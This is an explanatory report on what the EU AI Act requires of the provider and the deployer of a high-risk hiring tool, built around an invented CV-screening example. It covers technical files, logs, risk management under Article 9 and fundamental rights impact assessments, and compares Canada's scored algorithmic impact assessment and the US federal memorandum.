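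| Sample file | Model card | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended uses and users, uses out of scope | Why somebody created the data set, suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Data | Brief entries on training and evaluation data | Detailed questions on contents, collection, cleaning and labelling |
| Accuracy by group | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Which groups appear in the data, but no model results |
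| Known limits | Caveats, recommendations and ethical considerations | Errors, noise and missing information |
| Changes | Model version and date | Who maintains the data set and how often they update it |

A firm with a good model card and datasheet would already have some of the material for parts 1 to 4. It would still lack most of the rest, including the risk-management system, the declaration and the monitoring plan. Both formats also describe a component, whereas the Act's file covers the whole system, including the screen where the recruiter sees the score.

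The older model card format is more demanding on one point, because Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of groups, which Annex IV does not mention. Suppose 60 of the 80 applicants with a career gap are women, and the tool missed 17 of them, or 28%. The sample file does not show this, because the tool missed only 7% of the women without a gap and the overall rates for women and men came out almost equal. The other large difference is who can read the document. Developers usually publish model cards, while a technical file goes to authorities and notified bodies, so journalists and rejected applicants cannot check it.

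### Instructions, logs and how long they last

The firm does not have to show the council its technical file either, but it must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, conditions that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could harm people, oversight measures, maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs. They must also help users interpret the output, since a recruiter might otherwise take a score of 54 for a 54% chance that the applicant is suitable.

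The instructions need to give performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the firm used this phrase to leave out its group results, recruiters would not know to take a second look at low-scoring applicants with career gaps. A firm selling a hiring tool would probably struggle to justify the omission.

The tool must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log has to show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems choose which events to record, as long as the logs help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The engineering guide *Record Keeping* suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected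 outputs and any changes users make.

Such a log could show that the tool gave an applicant 41 points and that a recruiter rejected her two minutes later, but it might not show whether the recruiter read her CV. The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation and oversight that nobody exercises, and that logs of system events miss them. It proposes a minimum record of how people and the system work together. The argument applies well to hiring, but a log of when each recruiter opened each CV would also let the council watch its staff closely, which they might reasonably object to.

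The ten-year retention period covers the technical file, the quality-system documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies. It starts at the sale, so the file may no longer exist if a council is still using the tool in the eleventh year. Each member state must set rules to keep the documents available to authorities if the firm goes bankrupt before the ten years are up, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page.

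Logs can be deleted much sooner. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires a provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to the council for logs on its own servers. If an applicant is rejected in January and complains in September, nobody may be able to reconstruct her score. Logs from a tool that can give rise to discrimination claims probably need to be kept longer than six months.

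### The simplified form

The 2024 Act already provided for small and medium-sized companies to supply the Annex IV information in a simpler way. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are too large for that category but employ fewer than 750 people. A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept.

As of early December 2026, the simplified form for small companies does not appear to exist. The Commission's page on Article 11 reproduces the duty to create the form but does not offer one, and the article sets no deadline. Related templates are further along. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for the monitoring plan in part 9, and it has already asked for comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback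 on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Until the form appears, a small company has to plan for all nine parts in full.

Even when it does, the savings may be modest. The form changes only how a company presents the information, so it must still collect the data and run the tests. Documents and records made up only 15% of the cost per system in the 2021 study. The rule on notified bodies stops an assessor from insisting that a small maker of medical software use the long version, but it doesn't help the CV firm, which needs no notified body. A market surveillance authority could presumably still ask the firm for the evidence behind a brief entry.

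### Information from suppliers and former providers

Few firms know enough to complete the file on their own. Suppose the CV firm uses another company's language model to read the applications. The firm can describe how it integrated the model into its tool, as part 2 requires, but it does not know what text the model was trained on.

Article 25 requires the firm and its supplier to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies that these agreements must cover. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence do not have to sign an agreement unless the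 component is a general-purpose model.

The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which leaves much of its content to negotiation. A small firm that buys access to a model on standard terms cannot demand much. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody would have to use them.

Different rules apply when a customer takes over a finished system and becomes its provider. The council could do this by retraining the CV tool on its own hiring records, if the firm's assessment had not foreseen the change and it affected compliance. The firm would then no longer be the provider of that particular system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it would have to give the council:

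- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If a customer only changes the name on the product, the two companies can agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.

An initial provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, as the seller of the office chatbot might. The CV firm cannot rely on this exclusion because its tool is high-risk from the start. A council that ranked applicants with the chatbot anyway would struggle to write part 2 and would do better to buy a product intended for hiring. The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, as listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

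### Where files fail

Frequent change is the most obvious difficulty. *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain* points out that companies keep updating and repurposing AI systems and adding other companies' models, data and cloud services. If the CV firm released an update every two weeks, it would produce 260 versions in ten years. An applicant rejected under version 2.1 needs the test results for that version, but an up-to-date file may describe a very different tool. Part 6 requires a description of relevant changes, but Annex IV does not expressly require the firm to keep every earlier edition of the file. The firm should keep them anyway and record the version number with each score.

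The Act allows a provider to plan for some changes, because the definition of a substantial modification in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes changes foreseen in the initial conformity assessment. The firm could write in its file that it will retrain the tool every three months on the same kinds of data, and release the new version only if it misses no more than 15% of qualified applicants in any group. It could then update the tool within those limits without a new assessment. That rule would bar the version in the sample file, which misses 25% of applicants with a career gap. A less careful firm might set the limit at 40%, which would allow almost any change, so an inspector needs to read the limits as closely as the results.

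Software can do part of the updating. Each time the firm trains a new version, its system could record the data, settings and test results, fill in the accuracy table and block the release if a result falls outside the limits. *Data Governance*, from the same engineering guide as the advice on logs, separates the practices that developers can automate from those they cannot, and *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes how to collect the contents of the instructions in structured form. Automation makes the file less likely to describe an outdated model. But no program can determine whether past interview decisions are a fair measure of suitability, an assumption on which all the figures in the sample file depend.

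Gaps in the information from the model supplier are harder to fix. The supplier may change its model without warning, which could shift the CV tool's scores even though the firm has changed nothing. The firm can protect itself by contracting for a fixed version and repeating its group tests before moving to a new one. These tests show how the tool behaves even when the supplier discloses little about its training data, but they cannot detect whether the model saw the test CVs during training, which would make the results look better than they should.

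Suppliers also have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret, and Article 25 preserves trade-secret protection when an initial provider hands over information. A supplier can still let the new provider test the model, and report known failures, without sharing the code or the model's internal parameters. However, the supplier is usually the only party that knows whether a withheld document contains a secret.

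Firms may also write text just to satisfy a template. A firm could fill in the entry on known limits with "performance may vary between groups", which is true of nearly every AI system and could not be contradicted by any test. If it instead wrote "the tool missed 25% of qualified applicants with a career gap", the council could act on that and an inspector could check it. A standard form makes the vague version easier to produce, and a language model can now write pages of it in seconds. But a form with a separate box for each group's error rate would make a missing number obvious, unlike long free text. The Commission could still design its simplified form that way.

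## How a risk-management system works

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk-management system, document it and run it throughout the AI system's life. The risk-management system is a procedure that staff follow, and the provider describes it in part 5 of the technical file. The provider must find the risks, estimate them, reduce them, test whether the reductions worked, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 gives a fair amount of guidance on the early steps but almost none on how to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

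### From finding risks to testing

According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the hazardous situation that exposes somebody to it (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*). In the CV-screening tool, the hazard might be a tendency to score career gaps too low. The hazardous situation arises when someone with a gap applies and the recruiter trusts the score, and the harm is that the applicant unfairly loses an interview. Tracing the harm back to its cause helps the firm see where to intervene, either by retraining the tool or by changing what the recruiter sees.

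Next, the provider estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse can result from ordinary human behaviour or from connections to other software. For example, a council might link the tool to its email program so that low scores trigger automatic rejections, which would make each scoring error more serious because no recruiter could catch it.

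Article 9 is not entirely clear about which risks a provider must act on. One paragraph requires measures only against the risks the provider identified in intended use, but a later one calls for reducing all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which would include risks from misuse. A firm that estimated the effect of automatic rejections and then did nothing about it would be relying on a very narrow reading of the article.

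After the sale, the provider must also evaluate risks that appear in its monitoring data. Suppose a popular job site changes its CV format and the tool begins to misread every CV from that site. The provider could not have tested for this, but it has to deal with the problem once it appears in customers' data. Article 9 requires regular reviews but does not set an interval. A provider that retrains its tool every three months would sensibly review the risks each time.

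The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A council that recruits 17-year-old apprentices should therefore ask how the tool scores very short CVs. The draft standard's definition of vulnerability includes people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause. Many of the council's applicants would meet that definition.

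Testing helps the firm choose between risk-management measures and shows, before the sale, that the tool performs consistently. The firm has to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Otherwise, it could measure an error rate of 9.5% and then set the limit at 10%.

Thresholds should also allow for chance. If the firm sets a limit of 8% for a group and measures 7%, it needs to have tested about 2,000 people from that group to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The test in the sample file included only 80 qualified applicants with a career gap.

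Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, the firm can't stop the council from cutting the number of interviews, and that risk is better considered in the council's own impact assessment. Separate duties on model providers deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. But a provider could easily use this limit to avoid responsibility for risks it could reduce. The firm might argue that recruiters who don't read CVs are the council's problem, even though it could design the tool to hide each score until the recruiter has opened the CV.

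### Design first, warnings last

Article 9 also sets the order in which the provider should consider measures for reducing risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

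A design measure against the bias on career gaps would be to retrain the tool on records of who later did the job well, instead of who got an interview. As a control, the software could send every low-scoring CV with a career gap to a second recruiter. The instructions could also warn the council that the tool is less accurate for these applicants. The warning is the cheapest measure but the least reliable, because it works only if every recruiter reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Safety engineers have long used the same order of preference for machines, fitting a guard over a blade before relying on a warning sticker.

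The provider must consider the knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. A table of error rates might be enough for a hospital's statistics department, but a council recruiter needs to know which CVs to read again. Measures can also conflict. Deleting all dates from CVs might reduce bias against people with career gaps, but it would make the tool less accurate for jobs that require recent experience. The provider must decide how to strike the "appropriate balance" that Article 9 requires in such cases.

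Article 9 does not make clear when a provider may stop reducing risk. It requires reduction as far as technically feasible, but it also refers to residual risk that is acceptable. This could mean that the provider can stop once the risk is acceptable, or that it must continue for as long as engineers can find improvements. They nearly always can, since more data will usually lower an error rate a little.

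Medical device makers had a similar dispute over ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of their products. Annexes to its 2012 European edition warned that EU law required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, including those they considered acceptable, and that manufacturers could not count information for users as a reduction in risk.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that a similar "as far as possible" test in the Commission's proposal was unworkable. It favoured the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and allowed providers to weigh costs against benefits. The final wording does not clearly adopt either approach. A firm would be wise to record which further measures it considered and why it rejected them, because an inspector may take the stricter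 view.

### A worked example

This example uses new invented figures, separate from those in the sample file. Of the council's 10,000 applicants a year, 8,000 have no long career gap (group A) and 2,000 have one (group B). Tests indicate that if the council used the tool as intended, it would wrongly reject 6% of group A and 10% of group B, meaning that these applicants are suitable but would get no interview. That is 480 people in group A and 200 in group B, or 680 in total.

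The firm retrains the tool on more CVs with career gaps, and the rate for group B falls to 7%. The council would now wrongly reject 140 people in that group and 620 overall. The measure helps 60 people a year and narrows the difference between the groups from four percentage points to one.

The arithmetic does not show whether 620 is acceptable. It does not even show that the firm chose the right measure, because the same effort might have produced a different tool:

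| Version of the tool | Group A wrongly rejected | Group B wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 (6%) | 200 (10%) | 680 |
| Retrained on more CVs with career gaps | 480 (6%) | 140 (7%) | 620 |
| Improved for group A only | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 600 |
| Adjusted to give equal rates | 520 (6.5%) | 130 (6.5%) | 650 |

The version improved for group A wrongly rejects the fewest people overall, but its rate of wrongful rejection is twice as high for group B as for group A. The version with equal rates would wrongly reject 40 more people in group A than the original tool would. Choosing between these versions means deciding how much equality matters compared with the total number of mistakes, which further testing cannot settle.

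The answer also depends on what would happen without the tool. If recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 900 suitable people, the version that wrongly rejects 620 is a clear improvement, but if they would reject 500, the council should not buy it. Article 9 does not expressly require this comparison. The number of customers matters too, because the same tool will tend to make the same mistake about the same CV every time. If five councils use it, one person could miss out on an interview at all five, whereas five recruiters would make different mistakes.

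The firm must judge the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk. It needs both judgements because several small risks can fall on the same people. For example, an older applicant returning from long-term illness may send a scanned CV with a career gap, and the tool handles both scanned CVs and career gaps badly.

### Whose risk other frameworks address

Companies can choose from many risk-management frameworks, but none of those below would let the firm determine whether 620 is acceptable. Some also mainly cover risks to the company.

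| Framework | Whose risk it addresses | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | People whose health, safety or rights the system may affect | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | People, organisations and ecosystems | No |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | The organisation that uses it | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Mainly the organisation, though it also considers effects on others | No |
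| ISO 14971 (2019) | Patients, users and others, as well as property and the environment | Not in itself, but EU medical device law recognises it |

NIST, the US standards agency, organises its framework around four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities, and "map" covers working out what the system is for and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers metrics and tests, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat, treating them and watching the results. The last three correspond fairly closely to the steps of Article 9, while much of "govern" resembles the quality management system that the AI Act requires separately. A firm that already follows the framework would have useful material for its technical file. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) lists in its *Artificial Intelligence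 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

The NIST framework leaves an organisation to set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear. It also lists transferring a risk to somebody else as a possible response. Transferring risk makes sense for a company's own losses. The CV firm could buy insurance against discrimination claims and greatly reduce its financial risk, but the council would still wrongly reject 620 people, and the insurance would do nothing to satisfy Article 9.

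The difference is greatest with ISO 31000, a guide to risk management for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. An organisation using it would consider harm to applicants, but could treat that harm as one threat among many to its reputation and legal position. It might then rank a tool's bias as a small risk if nobody was likely to notice it.

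The European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected in 2024 that existing international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas standards for the Act should address risks to individuals. Its paper, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, adds that documents containing only guidance cannot give providers a presumption of compliance. This excludes ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which contain only guidance.

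ISO 14971 is much closer to Article 9 because it deals with harm that a product may do to people. Manufacturers do not have to use it, but those that follow the European edition are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of medical device law. The AI Act allows a device maker to combine its Article 9 work with its existing risk procedures. The 2026 amendments also allowed the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those of Article 9, where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so a maker of surgical robots cannot yet know how much of Article 9 it will have to follow.

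### The European standard in preparation

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing prEN 18228 for providers that want to show they comply with Article 9. The 71-page draft builds on established practice in product safety. It covers planning, risk analysis, testing, control and the evaluation of residual risk. Its annexes cover examples of hazards, fundamental rights, and the evidence a provider needs to support its criteria for acceptable risk.

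The European draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. ISO 14971 does the same for medical devices. It also lets manufacturers weigh a device's medical benefits against a risk that fails their criteria, a step that does not appear among the draft's headings. Leaving it out makes sense because a patient usually gets the benefit of a risky device, while most of the benefit of a CV-screening tool goes to the employer.

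The committee narrowed the draft before releasing it for comment. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the draft covered impacts on individuals, organisations, markets and society, and set out methods for judging whether a set of measures reduced risk to an acceptable level. A revised scope was then awaiting approval. The May version's statement of scope does not mention such methods and expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face. This brings the draft into line with JRC's objection, but may make the standard less helpful to a firm trying to decide whether its measures are sufficient.

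National standards bodies have been collecting comments since May. The Finnish consultation closed on 9 July (SFS, *Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026), and the German one ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). No result of the vote appears to be public. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the duties for listed uses begin. The standard will have legal effect only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The quality-management draft did not win enough votes when its consultation closed in January 2026, and the standards bodies published it nine months later. A similar setback for the risk standard would leave providers with very little time.

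To save time, the standards bodies have allowed drafts to skip the final vote if they pass the first one. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. A good argument for stricter rules on acceptable risk might therefore be considered too late to change the first edition that companies use.

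The draft also relies on an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that the committee had split that standard into three parts by July 2026, so the draft's reference to it is already out of date. The same document lists planned reports on a checklist for AI risks and on assessing effects on fundamental rights. A small firm may find the checklist easier to use than the risk standard, but the checklist will not provide the missing levels of acceptable risk.

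### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, because for most listed uses nobody else examines its documentation before the system is sold. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, and a court can find that a tool discriminates even if it meets the provider's own criteria.

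Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this approach in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that the proposal left choices about values to private standards bodies that had little experience of fundamental rights and were hard for the public to influence. The draft standard passes those choices on to the provider. It defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", but the firm that profits from the tool decides what those values allow, and the applicants bear the consequences. The draft describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider sets its criteria but does not require it, so a small firm under pressure to release its product will be tempted to skip it.

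Who writes the standards is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the process, with concerns that included transparency and the range of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would let outsiders see how the committee reached its decisions, but the provider would still set its own limits.

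Supporters of the approach can point to product safety, where manufacturers have made such judgements for decades. The maker of an infusion pump knows more than any official about how it can fail. An error rate fixed in law could not suit every use and would soon be out of date. If the firm must write down its criteria in advance, an inspector also has something definite to challenge. The firm would struggle to defend a 10% limit for group B if its competitors achieved 5%, because the Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

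This is a good argument for letting providers do the analysis but a weaker one for letting them set the limit, at least for a tool like this. A notified body reviews the files of most higher-risk medical devices, and a patient can usually weigh the risk of treatment against the chance of getting better. Job applicants have neither protection, and they do not choose the tool or gain much from a council's faster paperwork.

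Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested a middle course in which regulators give detailed guidance or take part in these judgements, and affected people have real influence over them. For hiring tools, regulators could publish the error rates they would normally question and let providers justify any exceptions. Providers would still do the technical work, but applicants would not have to depend on each provider's idea of fairness.

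### Whether harms to rights can be scored

Many risk managers score probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. A fault that almost always delays applicants' confirmation emails might score 5 for probability and 1 for severity. A fault that very rarely rejects an applicant because of a disability might score 1 and 5. Both come to 5, but discrimination lawyers would not treat them as equal. The multiplication also assumes that a harm scored 4 is exactly twice as bad as one scored 2, and nobody has measured whether that is true, even for physical injuries.

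Rights raise a further problem because they can be violated without visible damage. The draft standard counts interference with a fundamental right as harm in itself, and gives the example of someone reading another person's private information without consent, which the victim may never find out about. A severity scale based on injury or lost income would rate such a violation near zero.

The draft partly avoids the problem by stating that severity need not be a number. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows interference with under certain conditions. If a system would violate an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, a low probability score should not be enough to make the risk acceptable. For a qualified right, the provider has to check whether the interference meets the law's conditions before comparing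 scores. For example, an employer can justify a practice that disadvantages one group only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Refusing to count anything would be worse, because without the rates of 10% and 7% the firm could not tell whether retraining had helped group B. Courts already compare figures for different groups when they consider discrimination claims. Device makers rank burns, infections and deaths on the same severity scale to decide which problem to work on first, without assuming that any number of burns is equivalent to a death. A provider could use a scale for rights in the same way.

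The safest method is probably to count the people a fault affects, describe in words what happens to them, and set limits that apply even when breaking them would lower the total. Suppose the firm decides that no group's rate of wrongful rejection may be more than one percentage point above another's, and then chooses the version with the lowest total among those that meet this limit. It would choose the version that leaves 620 wrongful rejections over the one that leaves 600. With a limit of five points, it would choose the version that leaves 600, in which people with career gaps are twice as likely to lose an interview unfairly.

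## Impact assessments by organisations that use AI

A firm that sells a CV-screening tool assesses the tool's risks in general. An impact assessment covers one customer's use of the tool, and the customer has to write it because the harm depends on facts the firm does not have. A council that uses the tool, for example, knows who applies for its jobs, how busy its recruiters are and what a rejected applicant can do about a mistake.

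Suppose the council buys the retrained tool from the worked example, which wrongly rejects 6% of applicants without a long career gap and 7% of those with one. The firm's total of 620 wrongful rejections a year assumed that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants had a gap. If a large local factory has closed, the number might be 4,000. The total would then rise only to 640, but the number of people with career gaps who are wrongly denied an interview would double from 140 to 280.

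Staffing could matter even more, because the firm's error rates assume that recruiters use the tool as intended. If the council has just halved its recruitment team, the remaining staff may stop reading low-scoring CVs, and the rates in the technical file would then no longer describe what happens to applicants.

### Who must assess under Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the duty falls on:

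- public bodies, for all the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure
- private organisations that provide public services, for the same uses
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

The Act's recitals mention education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private organisations may provide public services. A private hospital is therefore probably covered. The duty does not apply to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so even a public hospital would not need this assessment for a surgical robot.

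Most private employers are exempt from the assessment. The council would have to assess how the CV tool affects the rights of the 10,000 applicants it screens a year, but a supermarket chain that used the tool to screen 200,000 would not. A bank would have to assess the system that scores its borrowers but not the one that screens its job applicants. An applicant rejected by a biased tool loses as much at the supermarket as at the council, although there is a case for expecting more of public bodies because people cannot choose a different tax office.

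Private employers still have the other duties of a deployer. Before they use a high-risk system on their staff, they must also inform the affected workers and their representatives, but they can do so without examining how the system affects anyone.

### What the council has to write

The assessment has six elements. The entries on the right are from an invented example in which the council starts using the tool in May 2028, five months after the duty takes effect for listed uses.

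| Element | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | Recruiters see the scores when they choose whom to interview. The council does not use the tool for senior management posts, on which the firm has not tested it. |
| Period and frequency of use | Three years, with about 10,000 applications a year. |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, in particular about 4,000 a year with long career gaps, people with disabilities, and 17-year-olds applying for apprenticeships. |
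| Specific risks of harm to them | The tool may wrongly reject 280 people a year with career gaps. In busy weeks, recruiters may reject low scorers without reading their CVs. |
| Human oversight | Recruiters must open a CV before the software shows its score. A second recruiter rereads low-scoring CVs with a career gap. |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The head of recruitment can suspend the tool. Rejected applicants can ask for another recruiter to read their CV. |

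The council depends on the firm for the fourth element because it must consider the firm's instructions for use when it describes the risks. If the firm had left its results for particular groups out of those instructions, the council could not have calculated the figure of 280.

Article 27 does not require the council to decide whether 280 wrongful rejections are too many, to compare the tool with recruiters working alone, or to explain why it needs the tool. The council could report all the wrongful rejections it expects, send the assessment to the market surveillance authority and start using the tool the next day. It must enclose the completed questionnaire, but it does not need the authority's approval. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed urgent use of a system before its conformity assessment, for instance for reasons of public security.

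The duty applies to the first use. If the council later considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information, but Article 27 sets no review date. A council that never checks how many of its applicants have career gaps will not notice if the number changes. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the provider. This would save work for ten similar councils that use the tool in the same way, but the firm could also give every customer the same document, which could not mention the factory closure.

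The AI Office must produce a template for the questionnaire. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty to carry out the assessment and proposes key elements for a model template. A good template could include questions that require numbers where Article 27 requires only a description, but it cannot add a duty to stop using the system.

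### The data protection impact assessment

The council will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment too, because using software to rank thousands of job applicants is likely to count as high-risk processing under Article 35 of the GDPR. This duty also applies to private employers, so the supermarket chain would have to do one even though Article 27 of the AI Act exempts it from the fundamental rights impact assessment.

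The organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out its safeguards. It must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Under the AI Act, it uses the provider's instructions to help carry out the assessment.

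Data protection law is stricter than Article 27 when an assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce. The organisation must then consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing. However, the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, so it can avoid the consultation by judging its safeguards generously.

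Under the 2024 version of the AI Act, a deployer's fundamental rights assessment was to complement its data protection assessment. The 2026 amendment instead lets deployers refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment, or copy them in, where those sections already meet a requirement of Article 27. The new questionnaire must allow such references.

The council should be able to easily reuse the descriptions of the recruitment process and the people affected from its data protection assessment. The risk section needs more care, because a data protection assessment often concentrates on whether staff collect too much information or store it insecurely. A tool can handle every CV lawfully and securely and still give people with career gaps unfairly low scores.

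### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores a department's answers to an impact assessment, and the score determines what the department must do next. All new automated decision systems in federal departments have had to comply with the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2020. The directive covers software that only supports a decision as well as software that makes one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign off each result. The directive does not apply to Canadian companies or city councils.

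Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about what they are doing to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the maximum scores:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
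| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

A department may deduct 15% from its raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

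Suppose a federal department wants to use the CV tool, and the department's answers give a raw score of 90. To get the deduction, the department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points.

| Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

A single mitigation point therefore moves the project down a level. The consequences are considerable, as the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows:

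| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
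| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

With 61 mitigation points, a person would have to make each final decision about an applicant, but with one more point the software could do it. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so some details in the table may have changed. Under the 2026 guidance, the kind of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

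The weights are also debatable. Questions about data count for slightly more than questions about the decision's effects. A system with the highest scores for impact and type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would reach 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A real project would score points in other areas, but a simple program that uses little data and can seriously harm someone may still score lower than it should.

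A machine-learning tool used in employment insurance received a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points in the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which were produced with an older version of the questionnaire. These scores put the project at Level I, low enough that the department did not have to arrange an expert review or give notice to claimants.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when they publish the final results in English and French. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Assessing early is an advantage over Article 27 because a team can change its plans cheaply before it has bought or built anything.

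### The American memorandum and the Council of Europe's method

The US requirement for federal agencies comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition is narrower than Canada's because an agency can argue that a score was one consideration among many, and so not a principal basis for the decision.

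As issued, the memorandum required an agency to test such a system before use and write an impact assessment. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had not worked on the system had to review the assessment, and an official had to accept the remaining risk. The agency also had to monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

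Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency then had to publish a summary of the waiver.

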